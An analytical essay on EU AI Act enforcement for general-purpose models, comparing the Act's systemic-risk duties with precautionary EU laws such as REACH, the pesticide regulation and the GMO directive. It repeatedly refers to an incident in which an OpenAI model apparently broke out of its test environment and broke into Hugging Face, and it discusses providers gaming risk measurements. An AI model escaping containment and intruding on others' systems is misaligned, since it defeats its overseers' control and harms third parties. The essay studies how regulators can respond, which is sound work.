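A fine for the break-in itself would also be difficult because of its timing. The break-in happened in July, and the Commission gained the power to impose fines only in August, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* points out. EU law doesn't normally allow punishment under a provision that did not yet apply at the time. A fine would be easier to defend if it were for something the companies did or failed to do afterwards, such as leaving a risk assessment unchanged despite what the incident revealed.

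Scannell's reading would leave a serious gap, since a company could work for months with its most capable model before the Act applied to it. Other laws would still cover the damage. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the break-in, though OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. But lawsuits come after the harm that Article 55 is supposed to prevent. The exclusion also protects a lot of ordinary research, so it would be better for legislators to amend it than for the Commission to strain its wording.

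### Is the Commission too slow?

Politicians and campaigners have mostly complained that the Commission does too little. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, objected that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, and that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Office now has a complaint form, a channel for companies that build on others' models, and a tool for whistleblowers, so it depends a little less on what providers choose to publish.

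According to Uuk, the civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November wanted the Commission to use all its powers, from evaluations to market removal and fines. An evaluation would be easy to justify, because the Commission may investigate systemic risks without waiting for perfect answers to its letters. Removal would be much harder to justify, because the attack had ended months earlier and the Commission would have to explain why new safeguards were not enough.

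A shortage of staff may limit the Commission more than the law does. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), roughly one for each provider that reportedly received a request. The UK's AI Security Institute, which cannot issue fines, has more than 100 technical staff.

Because the Commission can demand safeguards only after an evaluation, a shortage of testers in effect raises the threshold for acting. If one evaluation takes six people three months, the whole unit could complete 24 a year by doing nothing else, or 12 while spending half its time reading providers' reports. Some companies release several models a year, so the Office would have to leave many models untested.

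The Commission can hire outside experts or appoint members of the scientific panel to help with the testing, but its own officials would still have to understand the results well enough to defend them in court.

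## How do these duties compare with EU laws that state the precautionary principle?

The Commission has to test models that are already on sale because no public authority had to approve them first. Some other EU laws require official approval before a company can sell a new product, and several of them name the precautionary principle.

### What the AI Act's silence implies

Chapter V of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models, does not mention the precautionary principle, and the rest of the Act does not appear to either. The legislators were familiar with the idea, as the European Parliament had proposed a code of conduct in 2017 under which robotics researchers would follow the principle.

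The precautionary principle can apply even when a law doesn't state it. *Fact or Fiction?* (Paulini 2020) explains that EU judges treat it as a general principle of EU law. In *Artegodan*, a 2002 case about slimming drugs, the Court of First Instance linked it to the treaties' aim of protecting health, consumers and the environment in all EU policies. The Commission could therefore invoke it against a model that helps people make pathogens. It would probably have less support in the case law if the danger were to elections, which don't fit easily under health, consumer or environmental protection.

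In 2019 the Court of Justice held that a law doesn't comply with the precautionary principle merely by referring to it. The legislators must also make sure that authorities get enough information to assess the risks to health. The case, which Paulini discusses, began when activists damaged weedkillers containing glyphosate in a French shop. At their trial, they argued that the EU's pesticide law was incompatible with the principle, partly because companies supply the evidence that their own products are safe. The Court found nothing that made the law invalid, but added that authorities should not always give the most weight to the applicant's own studies.

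Paulini complains that the Court hardly applied this test, because it looked only at the text of the pesticide law and ignored problems in practice. The AI Act would also do fairly well if judged only on its text. The AI Office receives signatories' reports, can ask any provider for more information, and can test models itself. The Court's approach would leave out whether a few dozen officials can make use of these reports and powers.

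A stated principle helps most when a law is ambiguous. The EU's directive on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) exempts some older ways of causing mutations. In 2018 the Court of Justice had to decide whether the exemption also covered newer gene-editing techniques, and it ruled that it did not, partly because of the directive's precautionary purpose. A statement of the principle in the AI Act would have helped the Commission argue that the exclusion for testing doesn't cover a model that breaks out of its test. Without one, the Commission can still cite the general principle, but judges would have less reason to think the legislators wanted a narrow exclusion.

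The case law also leaves open whether the precautionary principle permits or requires action. Paulini quotes judgments in which the institutions "may" act before a risk is fully apparent, and another in which an institution is "bound" to act once a risk exceeds what society deems acceptable. This duty to act would be hard to invoke against a Commission that left a dangerous model on sale, because nobody has set an acceptable level of risk for AI.

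### Four laws that name the principle

The table compares the systemic-risk duties with REACH (the EU's chemicals regulation), the Pesticides Regulation, the GMO directive and the General Food Law. Its columns follow the four questions about precaution.

| Law | What triggers the duty or power? | Who supplies the evidence, and who loses without it? | Can the product be on sale meanwhile? | When does someone look again? |
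|---|---|---|---|---|
| REACH (2006) | A company makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year | The company, which can't register without the required data | Not before registration | When new information appears or authorities ask for more tests |
| Pesticides Regulation (2009) | A company wants to sell a new active substance | The company, which gets no approval if doubts remain | No | When the approval expires |
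| GMO directive (2001) | A company wants to release or sell a GMO | The company, which gets no consent if doubts remain | No, and field trials also need consent | When the consent expires, after at most ten years |
| General Food Law, Article 7 (2002) | An assessment finds possible harm, but scientists are uncertain | Mostly the authorities, but businesses may lose sales despite the doubt | Yes, until the authorities act | Within a reasonable time |
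| AI Act and Code | A model has high-impact capabilities | The provider when it judges its own risks, the Commission when it demands safeguards | Yes, once a signatory judges the risks acceptable | At least every six months for a signatory's most capable models |

Of the EU laws that state the precautionary principle, REACH, the chemicals regulation, is the most similar to the systemic-risk duties. Article 5 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006) is headed "No data, no market". Article 1(3) makes companies responsible for ensuring that their substances do no harm, and describes the rules as "underpinned by the precautionary principle". Umweltbundesamt, the German environment agency, explains in *REACH* that companies supply the data and assess the risks themselves, and the authorities check the files.

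REACH puts the burden of proof only partly on companies, although the Cyprus Ministry of Labour concludes that it "places the burden of proof on the companies". When a company registers a substance, the European Chemicals Agency first checks only that the file is complete. The company can normally begin selling after three weeks, without any official having to agree that the substance is safe. If the authorities later want to restrict it, they have to show an unacceptable risk. The burden shifts fully only for certain highly dangerous substances, such as some carcinogens. For those, a company needs permission and must show either that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

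Like chemical companies, AI providers do their own tests, write their own assessments and sell without needing approval. But annexes to the chemicals law list the tests a company has to do, based on the quantity it sells. An AI provider has to choose tests that reflect the state of the art, and experts may disagree about which those are. A chemical is also automatically barred from sale if its file is missing. A provider that skips its risk assessment breaks the AI Act but can still release its model unless the Commission finds out and intervenes.

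Experience with REACH suggests that a duty to submit evidence doesn't guarantee good evidence. Most of the files the European Chemicals Agency examined closely in 2018 lacked important safety information. The agency picks files it has doubts about, so the average file was probably better. The AI Office might find similar gaps once it starts comparing providers' reports with its own tests.

The GMO directive is stricter than the AI Act at an earlier stage, because a company needs consent even for a field trial. The company is also expected to move from the laboratory to small trials and then to larger ones as evidence builds up. If AI testing needed similar consent, OpenAI would have had to explain to officials how it had sealed off its test environment before it ran the experiments that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The officials might have missed the flaw, but they would have had a chance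 to find it.

The General Food Law states the precautionary principle but lets businesses sell ordinary food without prior approval. Article 7, which according to Paulini contains the first definition of the principle in EU legislation, lets officials act provisionally on a possible harm. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission needs "serious and substantiated concern" before it can demand safeguards on an AI model. The AI Act therefore requires more of companies before a sale than food law does for ordinary food, but gives officials less freedom to act on uncertain evidence afterwards.

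### A pesticide waits for approval, a model does not

Recital 8 of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009* (2009) requires industry to demonstrate that its pesticides do not harm human or animal health. A new active substance, the ingredient that kills the pest or weed, goes through these steps:

1. The company sends its studies to one member state, which normally has a year to write a draft assessment.
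2. EFSA reviews the draft and publishes its conclusions.
3. The Commission proposes to approve or refuse the substance, and a committee of member states votes.
4. If the substance is approved, the company still needs national permission for each product that contains it.

The Commission estimates that the first three steps take two and a half to three and a half years. Until they are complete, the company can't sell the substance as a pesticide, however confident its own scientists are.

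An AI provider that has signed the Code judges the risks itself and reports to the AI Office by the day of release. It can start selling that day, even if the Office has not read the report. A provider outside the Code does not have to submit this report.

Scientific doubt therefore has different consequences for pesticides and AI models. In 2019 EFSA could not rule out that the insecticide chlorpyrifos damages DNA, and it also had evidence of harm to children's developing brains. It concluded that no safe level of exposure could be set, and the Commission refused to renew the approval. When Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make weapons, it added safeguards and released the model. The cases aren't equivalent, because the evidence against chlorpyrifos was stronger. But the pesticide's makers had to persuade a public authority, while Anthropic made the release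 decision itself.

Safeguards also count for less under the pesticide law. Paulini calls it "hazard-based", meaning that certain harmful properties, such as causing cancer, normally rule a substance out even if people could handle it safely. A hazard-based AI law would refuse any model that could design a dangerous virus, whatever filters its provider had added. The Code instead lets a provider argue that its safeguards make the risk acceptable. The pesticide law does allow exceptions, for example when farmers have no other means of controlling a serious danger to plants.

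Another difference is that pesticide approvals expire. The company has to apply again, and a renewal lasts at most 15 years. The Commission has often extended old approvals when reviews ran late, but in 2025 the General Court ruled that it could not do this automatically. So even under this strict system, some pesticides stay on the market with outdated evidence.

Would it make sense to make AI models wait too? Suppose each month of delay costs society €50 million, because people have to use the previous model instead of a better one. A dangerous model would do €1 billion of damage a month, and without an approval procedure the Commission would need six months to stop it. If the procedure catches every dangerous model, it is worthwhile when

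p × 6 × €1,000 million > T × €50 million,

where p is the probability that the model is dangerous and T is the delay in months. A three-month procedure is worthwhile if p exceeds 2.5%. A three-year procedure, like the one for pesticides, is worthwhile only if p exceeds 30%.

On these invented figures, copying the pesticide procedure would probably be a mistake for most models, but a quick check might not be. That changes if the provider publishes the model's weights, because the Commission then can't stop the damage after six months. If the damage lasted five years, even the three-year procedure would be worthwhile above 3%.

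In one respect, the calculation overstates the benefit of approval, because no procedure catches every dangerous model. Pesticide assessors can use standard tests that laboratories have refined over decades. AI officials would have less interest in a quick release than providers do, but they would often have to rely on the same uncertain tests and wouldn't necessarily know more.

### Is the Act precautionary, or is it risk management?

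The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, calls both the Act and a 2023 American executive order precautionary because they require developers to manage risks actively (*Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation*, 2024). That criterion is too broad to be useful. Building codes also require people to manage the risk of fire, but few would call them precautionary, since that risk is well established.

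*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* makes the narrower claim that the Act tries to reconcile precaution with proportionality. The Act's bans are the clearest sign of precaution, but they cover particular uses of AI, not general-purpose models, so little about Article 55 follows from this argument.

The law professor Margot Kaminski prefers to call such laws risk regulation. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), she explains that many scholars use the term to mean measuring and reducing risks but largely accepting them in return for benefits. Supporters of this approach worry about rules that are too strict, while supporters of precaution worry about rules that are too weak. Kaminski found that legislators had mostly chosen the language of risk regulation over that of precaution, and that none of the AI laws she studied included a true licensing system.

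In *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, a Lawfare summary of the same research, Kaminski calls this a significant choice about values. Legislators who try to improve a technology have usually already accepted that people will use it.

Kaminski was writing about a draft, and mostly about systems used for sensitive purposes, but her description fits Article 55 well. The article is based on the assumption that providers will release their models. The Code is somewhat more precautionary because a signatory must not proceed until it has judged the risks acceptable. But Kaminski counts American drug regulation as precautionary because a medicine stays off the market until a public agency is satisfied, whereas under the Code the company makes that judgment itself.

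She also warns about what the law professor Wendy Wagner calls the "science charade", in which experts make policy choices that look technical. The Code's risk tiers are an example, because a company's choice of where a tier starts can look like a test result.

Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the Act falls short even as risk regulation. He thinks good risk regulation needs solid evidence and a comparison of risks with benefits, and that the Act has too little of either. He quotes the Commission's admission in its 2021 impact assessment that robust evidence of harm from AI "is scarce". He concludes that the risk categories came from a political compromise and are largely arbitrary. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported his research, which he describes as independent.

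His complaint about evidence is fair for 2021, but it doesn't show that the legislators were wrong to act. The precautionary principle is meant for cases where the evidence is incomplete but there is some scientific support for the concern, so a law that is weak as risk regulation can still be defensible as precaution.

Ebers is partly right about benefits, since Article 55 doesn't mention them. But precaution in EU law doesn't mean ignoring benefits. The Commission's 2000 guidelines call for weighing them, and a pesticide company has to show that its product clearly benefits plant production, whereas AI providers don't have to show that their models are useful.

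He also makes three objections to the duties for general-purpose models:

- Providers have no guidance on what counts as a systemic risk. This was true in 2024, but the Code has since given signatories a compulsory list and a method for finding other risks.
- Systemic risk concerns effects on the market or society and not the probability of harm. This seems wrong, because the Act's general definition of risk includes probability and nothing in Article 3(65) removes it.
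- France and Germany lobbied to keep their start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha below the compute threshold. If so, the number is less scientific than it looks, although a politically chosen threshold can still pick out roughly the right models.

More recent work concentrates on the term "systemic risk". Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the term mainly stands in for the fact that nobody knows what these models will do. Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* similarly criticizes the legislators for treating a contested idea as settled. Carey adds that a model either has systemic risk or doesn't, which fits badly with a law meant to adjust its duties to the size of the risk. The Code softens this by letting signatories do less work on smaller risks.

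Carey also argues that the Act leaves it to companies to define the risks they create. He wrote this while the Code was still in draft, and the final version only partly supports his claim. Independent experts led the drafting, and signatories can't drop the four specified risks. But companies decide how much of each risk is acceptable, which may matter more than which risks are specified.

One of his examples, which he takes from earlier writers, is the EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets. The rules let small fish escape because scientists thought this would preserve stocks. Later research suggested that catching the largest fish removed the ones most likely to produce large offspring. A precautionary law can rest on the same kind of mistake, which is why the provisional measures in food law need regular review. In the AI Act, the compute threshold is the obvious candidate for such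 a review.

Taken literally, Article 51 covers all of the most advanced models, even one with nearly perfect safeguards. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that it should cover only those that also present a systemic risk as the Act defines it, which would make the Act less precautionary. This reading is attractive in principle, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 52, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 51 AI Act*, which leaves it to the provider to demonstrate that its model is an exception.

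In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) see the Act as weighing possible harm against a system's purpose and the burden of regulating it. They contrast this with older EU laws on health and the environment, in which precaution played a key role. They suggest considering severity before probability, which suits harms that nobody has been able to quantify.

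They also warn of "risk hacking", where companies that can choose how to measure risk pick the method that keeps their products in a lower category. They are writing about AI systems, but model providers could do the same. A provider could pick a test its model does badly on, count refusals as failures, and set its tier just above the result. Under the pesticide law, EFSA would review the choice of test before the product went on sale. Under the Code, the AI Office can object, but by then the model may already have millions of users.
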